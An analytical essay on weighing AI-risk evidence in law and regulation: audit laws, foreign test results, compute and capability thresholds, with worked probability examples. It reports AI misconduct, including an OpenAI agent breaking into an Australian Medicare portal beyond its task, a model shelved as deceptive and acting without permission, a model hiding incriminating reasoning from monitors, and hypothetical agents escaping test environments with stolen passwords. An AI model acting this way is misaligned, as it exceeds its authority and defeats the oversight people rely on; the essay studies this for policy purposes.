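California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September, makes audits voluntary for developers. A state agency will designate independent organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and has until January 2028 to set the criteria. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

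Earlier versions of the bill would have given developers much more protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as granting civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also records a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so a private certificate would have shifted the burden of proof to the injured person. Under the final law, a judge can decide how much weight to give an audit based on how thorough it was, and can give a superficial one almost none.

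The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only people on a state register may sell audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. They may not seek a job with a company while they take part in its audit, or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains neither ban.

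In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. METR's access to Anthropic since October has some features of level 3, but METR doesn't have the authority to examine whatever it chooses.

According to AP, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that advertised its compliance and then broke its promise might face a claim of deception, but it could avoid that by publicly withdrawing from the accord.

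### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An auditor who depends on the company may be reluctant to find fault. In the earlier example, developers withheld 240 bad results and 70 good ones. Suppose an auditor examines all 310, clears every good one, and wrongly clears 24 of the bad ones. Then 24 of the 94 results she cleared are bad, or 26%, compared with 77% of all the withheld results. If she is more lenient and clears half of the bad ones, 120 of the 190 cleared results are bad, or 63%, so her approval is only weak evidence that a result is good.

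| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no payment from Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, regardless of the result | The act | The developer, which must publish a redacted report |
| California's SB 813 | The developer may pay, regardless of the result | The auditor and the developer, by agreement | The law does not require publication of an audit's results |

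SB 813 does not require audits to be published, so a developer could commission three, keep two critical ones private and present the third to a court as relevant evidence. A judge should ask how many audits the developer commissioned before giving weight to the one presented.

The Illinois act solves that problem but has a narrower scope. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own safety framework. She could truthfully report full compliance by a company whose framework allows it to release dangerous models, and someone judging the risk would still know very little about it.

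When audits are voluntary, someone also has to decide whether to have one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest in the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. METR did review the section on automated research. For the other sections, readers had to rely on Anthropic or on commentators without inside access.

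Both states forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one helped.

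Illinois could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund without giving anyone new access to secrets. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second team would also need access to the model. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors with no ties to the company. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned while AB 1405 was under consideration that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

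## How much should practice in other jurisdictions count?

A judge or regulator who lacks evidence at home can look at what people elsewhere have found and done. The UK's AISI may have tested the model, developers may already follow a stricter rule in Europe, or a German court may have considered a similar fear. These support different conclusions, even though lawyers might cite all of them as foreign practice.

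| Use of foreign practice | Example | Usual approach in American courts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of fact | AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | The judge applies the ordinary rules of evidence, then decides the weight |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A safeguard that developers use in Europe | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Legal model | The German court's test for apocalyptic risks | Persuasive at most |

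### A foreign test result

If Florida wanted to rely on AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks with its hacking filters off, the report would be hearsay unless its authors testified. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception in civil cases for factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Some federal courts have applied it to foreign agencies. Florida's own exception is narrower and generally leaves out officials' evaluations, so the state would probably have to call one of the researchers or another expert.

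Once the finding is admitted, its foreign origin is no reason to give it less weight. The judge still has to ask which version AISI tested, under what conditions, and what standard the foreign officials applied. A "serious and substantiated concern" raised by EU officials, for example, is not a finding that harm is more likely than not.

### What other companies do

The classic American case on industry custom is about tugboats. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts would have warned the tugs' captains to take shelter, but the owner, like most tug companies, had not supplied radios, and the crew's private sets were not working.

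Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, did not accept common practice in the industry as an excuse for tugs without working radios. A whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, he wrote, and it "never may set its own tests". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it could warn a crew of dangers they could not otherwise discover. The court held the tugs liable, along with the barges, which had also been unfit for the voyage.

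The decision is less radical than that quotation suggests. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent. He also pointed out that there was no settled custom to overrule, since one company supplied radios and the others left the matter to their crews.

An AI developer therefore cannot excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lack it too. A plaintiff can point to a competitor that does have the safeguard as evidence that it is practical. The rule against using a defendant's own later repairs as proof of fault does not usually cover another company's existing practices. The plaintiff would still have to show that the safeguard would have prevented or reduced the harm. In the tugboat case, the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast.

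A plaintiff could use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. If the three signatories can carry out a safety measure in Europe, they would struggle to argue that it is impossible in California. Meta's refusal would not settle what care requires. But signing also gave companies a simpler way to show that they complied with the AI Act, so their signatures are better evidence that the measures are feasible than that the companies think they are necessary.

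California law can make a foreign standard enforceable if a developer chooses to adopt it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to explain their approach to incorporating international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks. They don't have to adopt any particular standard, but they must comply with their own frameworks. A company that wrote a commitment from the EU code into its framework could therefore face a penalty in California for breaking it.

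### Borrowing a legal test

A foreign court's reasoning can persuade an American judge, but it cannot replace the test in American law. Under *Winter*, a federal judge can grant a preliminary injunction only if the harm is likely. She could not grant one just because science had not ruled out the harm, though the German constitutional court's test might allow that. She could still borrow the German judges' demand for a coherent explanation of how the harm would happen, since that would help her decide whether it was likely.

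Legislators can accept another government's rules, and SB 53 does so to a limited extent. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated rules counts as complying with California's reporting requirements, even if the federal rules do not require a report to the state. If it then breaks them, it also violates the California act. This option does not cover foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not replace one to California.

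The act takes a similar approach to the definition of "frontier model", which state officials must review every year, starting by January 2027. They must consider thresholds in international standards but align their recommendations with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

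| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notice the email |
| About 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
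| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

The government therefore knew nothing about the breach for 12 weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to learn more before contacting the affected organisations. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

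This evidence could be useful to a court elsewhere, but some of it is much stronger than the rest. The government's emails show when officials learned of the breach. Kwon's testimony is an admission about OpenAI's delay, and an American court could probably hear it as a statement by a party to the case. Australian courts generally may not rely on evidence given to a parliamentary committee, but that restriction does not bind a court in Florida. The account of what the agent did inside the portal comes largely from OpenAI. The company said that nobody's personal health records were accessed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Services Australia's server logs, if they are complete, could be used to check that claim independently.

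Parliament set up the committee in August to examine AI generally, before the government knew about the breach. On 12 October the committee advised the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

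On 10 November the Australian government proposed mandatory independent evaluation and prompt incident reporting, with a new regulator to enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of cyber risks, but that review only recommended that officials consider reporting requirements. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

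The committee's final report has 46 recommendations, which the law firm Piper Alderman summarises in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It suggests that companies training models overseas could meet Australia's requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then rely on foreign tests as evidence of fact, so it matters what the network's members do when they test together.

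### Who ran the joint tests?

The network's ten members are nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI (2026). It had published three joint tests by November 2026. In the latest, from July 2025, eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. Singapore ran the tests on fraud and leaks, while France and South Korea ran variations. Other members translated the tasks, checked the scores in their own languages and contributed to the analysis. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three joint tests.

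A lawyer who said nine governments had confirmed a result about fraud would therefore mostly be citing Singapore's runs. The other members did contribute independently by having people check the scores that AI models had given. These checks mattered most for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where the automated scores were least reliable.

For hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran the tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also notes. They used the same two models and the same two benchmarks, and started from the same settings before each varied some of them. Similar results would be good evidence that the findings didn't come from a mistake in one institute's equipment or by its staff. But any flaw in the benchmarks would have affected all three, and Seah and colleagues found that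 the choice of benchmark influenced success more than anything else they varied.

Chance also played a large part. On one benchmark, one of the models solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Two institutes that each tried such a task once could easily get different results without either making a mistake.

The published results do not name the models, and the institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, so a court could not use the results to judge a particular product. If Australia adopts the committee's suggestion, it will have to specify which institute tests each model, what access that institute gets, and whether Australian officials can see the transcripts.

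### Counting one source three times

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The odds are 1 to 9. Institutes in three countries then write their own tests, run them separately, and each conclude that the model can do it. If each finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, the judge multiplies the odds by 4 three times:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, which is a probability of 88%.

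Now suppose that three regulators announce the same conclusion, but all of them are repeating one report by the developer, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. The announcements add no further evidence, because the regulators would have repeated the report whether or not it was right. The odds are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so the claim is probably false on this evidence. A judge who counted the announcements separately would wrongly find it proved to the civil standard.

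Many real cases fall in between. If a regulator reads the developer's transcripts, endorses all correct reports and catches half of the mistaken ones, her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability from 31% to 47%. A second regulator who read the same transcripts would add less, because she would probably miss some of the same mistakes.

Hand faced a version of this problem in the tugboat case. Four other tows had sheltered from the coming storm, but three had followed the first, and he noted that its example had partly influenced them. They had also heard much the same forecast. He still found their conduct persuasive evidence that it was dangerous to continue, because they were impartial experts deciding at the time, but four independent decisions would have been stronger evidence.

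Laws can share a source too. New York's casualty threshold matches California's because New York's legislators adopted California's, so it is not a second independent judgment about how much harm counts as catastrophic.

Before a judge counts several foreign findings separately, she can ask:

- Who ran the model, and who only analysed or repeated the results?
- Who wrote the test and decided how to score it?
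- Which version of the model did each body test, and who supplied it?
- Did each body read the transcripts or only the developer's summary?
- Could the developer select the material or change what was published?
- How did each body learn of an incident, and would it have found out otherwise?

The last question is the most useful to ask about the Medicare breach. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email, the committee questioned OpenAI about it, and the nonprofits suing five developers cite news reports of it. All of their information about what the agent did appears to come originally from OpenAI's own review.

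Tests can also share a weakness even when different people write and run them, since a model that recognises one institute's test may recognise all three.

### When no other country has acted

If a developer argues that its model must be safe because no foreign government has restricted it, the strength of that argument depends on how likely those governments would have been to act if the model were dangerous. For example, Australia's failure to respond to the Medicare breach from 19 June until 11 September was no evidence about how serious the breach was, because no Australian official knew about it during that time.

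Suppose a regulator would restrict 10% of dangerous models and mistakenly restrict 1% of safe ones. If it hasn't restricted a particular model, a judge who initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10% should lower her estimate only to 9.2%. If the regulator would instead restrict 80% of dangerous models, her estimate should fall to 2.2%.

Few foreign bodies are close to that second figure. Some lack the means to run tests. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. Others lack legal power. AISI, for instance, can test a model but cannot order a company to withdraw it. The European Commission has that power but could not enforce these rules until August 2026, so the lack of an EU restriction is weak evidence about the risk from a model released that autumn. A government may also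 have done nothing because the developer never offered the model there.

A country's inaction would be much better evidence that a model is safe if its regulator had tested the model with safeguards off, had the power to restrict it, and published its reasons for deciding not to. Without such a decision, a long list of countries that have done nothing adds little, since they may all be unaware of a problem the developer has not disclosed.

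## How does this differ from judging risk by a fixed set of inputs?

Officials can avoid many of these arguments about weight and independence by deciding in advance which facts will count. A fixed-input rule assigns a risk class from those facts alone. A minimum driving age, for example, determines who may apply for a licence without considering how careful or reckless they are. A driving examiner instead makes an open judgement based on whatever the candidate does on the road. Most of the courts and regulators described so far judge like the examiner, but several AI laws start with a numerical threshold.

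### Lines drawn in computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

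A developer can estimate before training which side of the line a model will fall on. For a standard language model, the computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the EU's line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be above it. Nobody has to test the model to find this out.

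In the EU, a company whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. California uses training compute alone to decide whether a model is a frontier model.

### Why a simple rule might beat an expert

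When legal duties depend on how much computation a company uses in training, the company can know those duties before it starts. Anthropic, by contrast, did not know what standard it had to meet when the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June. A fixed threshold is also the same for every company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work over safety concerns in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to carry on. Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differed, but outsiders could not tell whether they were applying the same standard. Counting computation also costs much less than an audit.

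Research on prediction provides another argument. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' overall impressions with formulas that combined facts mechanically, for instance to predict whether a prisoner would break parole. In the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, the formula almost always did as well as the expert or better. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in only 6–16%. This pattern held regardless of how experienced the experts were.

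People weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, while a formula always gives them the same weight. A judge reading thousands of pages of transcripts is likely to be inconsistent too.

However, the researchers in those studies could check their formulas against many known outcomes. A parole formula can give weight to a prisoner's age because records show how often younger and older prisoners reoffended. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so legislators had no such record when they chose the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and nobody can find out whether models above it cause more catastrophes than models below it.

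A formula for judging risk may not need to be fitted to past outcomes, but outcomes are still needed to check that it works. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula giving every input equal weight could also predict better than experts, as long as someone had chosen relevant inputs and knew whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. A regulator could similarly give a model one point for each dangerous capability, past escape or weak safeguard. Dawes knew his formulas worked because he could compare them with outcomes, but a regulator could not use this method to tell a good scoring sheet from a bad one until the first catastrophe.

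Meehl also accepted that a formula can leave out a decisive fact. It might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. The attack on Hugging Face was a fact of this kind, because a count of operations would not have singled out the research model behind most of it. However, experts who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many.

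### Gaming and ageing

Once a threshold has legal consequences, companies have a reason to stay just below it. A developer could stop training early, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. Legislators anticipated some of this, so the AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither total includes the computation a finished model uses while working on a task, which can also make it more capable.

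The number also becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. Both models very probably exceeded the EU's threshold, so the presumption covered both, but ranking them by computation would have placed the less capable model higher. Epoch expected later models to use more computation again.

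Better training methods more steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this amount had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need one-eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. That would put it far below the American states' line and only just above the EU's, though it would be no less dangerous.

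### Drawing the line at what a model can do

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly judge risk by capabilities instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. Most describe the thresholds in words, which Microsoft said it prefers because qualitative thresholds are flexible. xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, relied more on benchmark scores. Magic promised to run a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model exceeded 50% on a public coding benchmark. That trigger is easy to apply, but a coding score is only indirect evidence about biological weapons.

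A threshold described in words combines the two methods. The developer sets the threshold in advance, but somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed it. Writing it down early can still be useful. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that conventional risk management sets its criteria for acceptable risk before anyone analyses the risk, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit the results.

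Two developers made four such judgements in less than two months of 2026, although the last one did not involve a capability threshold:

| Date | Model | Finding | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI cannot rule out critical hacking ability | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | The model has critical hacking ability | Began releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards |
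| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic treats it as able to help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, but not to replace top experts on new ones | Released it with expanded safeguards |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | The model is not well enough aligned | Confirmed that it had dropped the planned release |

### "Cannot rule out" and the Astra decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few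 days of striking test results. OpenAI later called the evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

Like a safety case, a "cannot rule out" trigger puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

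This low standard makes sense when the precaution is cheap. Suppose stricter security costs $100 million, and leaving a dangerous model without it would cost $10 billion on average. By the *A* / (*A* + *B*) formula, the developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so one evaluator might consider a danger ruled out at 5%, and another only at 0.1%. The trigger also becomes less informative as models improve, because it can't distinguish between new models if testers can't rule out the danger for any of them.

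OpenAI had more evidence for the September decision. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led assessments.

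The first definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but the published evidence is mostly about browsers and an operating system. No score settled the question, so OpenAI had to judge how well Astra would do against other targets. Its conclusion is reasonable, but another evaluator could have asked for tests on a wider range of targets first.

OpenAI paused work when it was unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level, then released the model once it was sure that it had. Its framework requires safeguards at that level but does not forbid release. In tests using known ways around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still had to judge whether that refusal rate, together with the other protections, was good enough.

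A list of capabilities can also leave out relevant evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, partly because it was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When METR compared the policies in December 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model can therefore become harder to monitor without crossing any of the framework's thresholds, but a judge weighing all the evidence could take that change into account.

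### Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic calls its two thresholds in this area CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

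Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model between the two, partly by comparing it with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The finding therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 correctly.

Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, which seems to correspond to a 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4. A third expert gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the score for help at a world-leading level. The average of the three scores is 2, but the median is 3, so even a mechanical rule would have required someone to decide how to combine them.

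In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of teams with specialists, which suggests that the model can replace some expertise. Anthropic still put the model below CB-2 because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

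An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was probably below the threshold. But it objected that the finding relied on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not reported any independent check of it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators. That addresses the objection about independent checks if at least one of them examined the biological evidence.

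Anthropic had also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had previously focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic considered the new wording a clarification. In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5 below the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The model might have crossed the threshold under the older wording. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a threshold that a company can change as its models approach it reassures outsiders less than one set by law.

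Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which made the exact classification less important. If a company takes precautions before a model reaches the threshold, a small error in judging where the model falls relative to it does less harm.

### When the tests run out

Capability thresholds also become outdated, because models become too capable for the tests. The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* argues that Anthropic's assessments for CB-2 and automated research have changed from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", since models keep getting top marks. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of its evaluations, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk since February 2026. This allows a fuller assessment but is somewhat less predictable than a fixed threshold.

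In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a more basic objection to the frameworks they reviewed, which dated from 2023 to 2025. Tests set only a lower limit on a model's capabilities, so a result below a framework's threshold does not prove that the model is below it. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including dangers that nobody has listed, and to say how much risk is acceptable. That would make the judgement easier to criticise, but the estimate for unlisted dangers would be mostly guesswork.

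OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows what problems an open judgement can catch. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was deceptive, didn't ask permission, and sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

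The model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A rule based on computing power or capability could not have distinguished useful persistence from dangerous persistence. But outsiders do not know exactly what threshold OpenAI used, so they cannot tell whether the company will apply the same one to the next model.

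### Two models judged both ways

Suppose a developer trains a model, Alder, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a skilled outside team finds nothing dangerous even with the model's safeguards off. Another developer trains Birch with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, but its agents have twice escaped a test environment using stolen passwords. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, used alone, would put Alder in the high-risk class but not Birch.

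An open judgement can use computing power as a starting point. Suppose that 10% of models above the line are dangerous and 2% of those below it. If the outside team's test matches the better one in the earlier example (80% detection, 5% false alarms), Alder's clean result again lowers its probability of being dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. If Birch's record is 20 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, the odds that Birch is dangerous rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of 29%.

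If a dangerous model again has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, the risk is about 0.11% for Alder and 1.4% for Birch. A judge using the 0.2% threshold would halt Birch and let Alder continue. On these figures, a rule that restricted every model above the line would wrongly restrict Alder, the safer model, and miss Birch.

The judge can also be wrong. If Alder recognised the test, so that the team would have caught only 30% of dangerous models, the risk is 0.38% and she should have halted Alder. If Birch's test environment was so badly designed that safe models often escaped too, Birch's record might be only twice as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. The risk would then be just under 0.2%, and the halt would have been a mistake. A count of operations is not vulnerable to either error because it does not depend on tests or incidents.

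### A rule for whom to examine

The two methods work better together. A fixed rule can determine which models to examine, with open judgement then used to decide what to do about them. Driving tests combine the two in this way, since applicants must reach a minimum age before an examiner can judge whether they pass.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are above the computing line and 10 of them are dangerous. Another 10 dangerous models are among the 900 below it. Regulators use the same test as before and restrict any model that it flags. They might also examine every model below the line that has had a serious incident, which in this example means 5 dangerous models and 20 safe ones. On average, the results would be:

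| Approach | Models examined | Dangerous models restricted, out of 20 | Safe models restricted, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict everything above the line | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Examine models above the line | 100 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Examine those and any with a serious incident | 125 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Examine every model | 1,000 | 16 | 49 |

With the incident trigger, regulators restrict a larger number of dangerous models than they would under a blanket rule, and far fewer safe ones. Examining every model would catch another four dangerous ones. That would be worth the money if the stakes were as high as in the earlier examples, but there are not enough competent auditors to do it.

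The EU's system already resembles this combination. The 10²⁵ threshold covers the largest models, the Commission can add others, and an alert from the scientific panel can start that process. By contrast, SB 53 places no duties on a company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations, whatever its agents do. California would need to require incident reports from smaller developers too, or rely on victims to come forward.

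Meehl's findings can also improve the second step. Reviewers could score a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour separately, on a scale they had agreed before seeing the results. They could also explain in writing any decision that departed from the scores. Officials could then compare the scores with the incidents that followed. Once they had done this for enough models, they could test a formula against real outcomes, though only for harms much smaller than a catastrophe.
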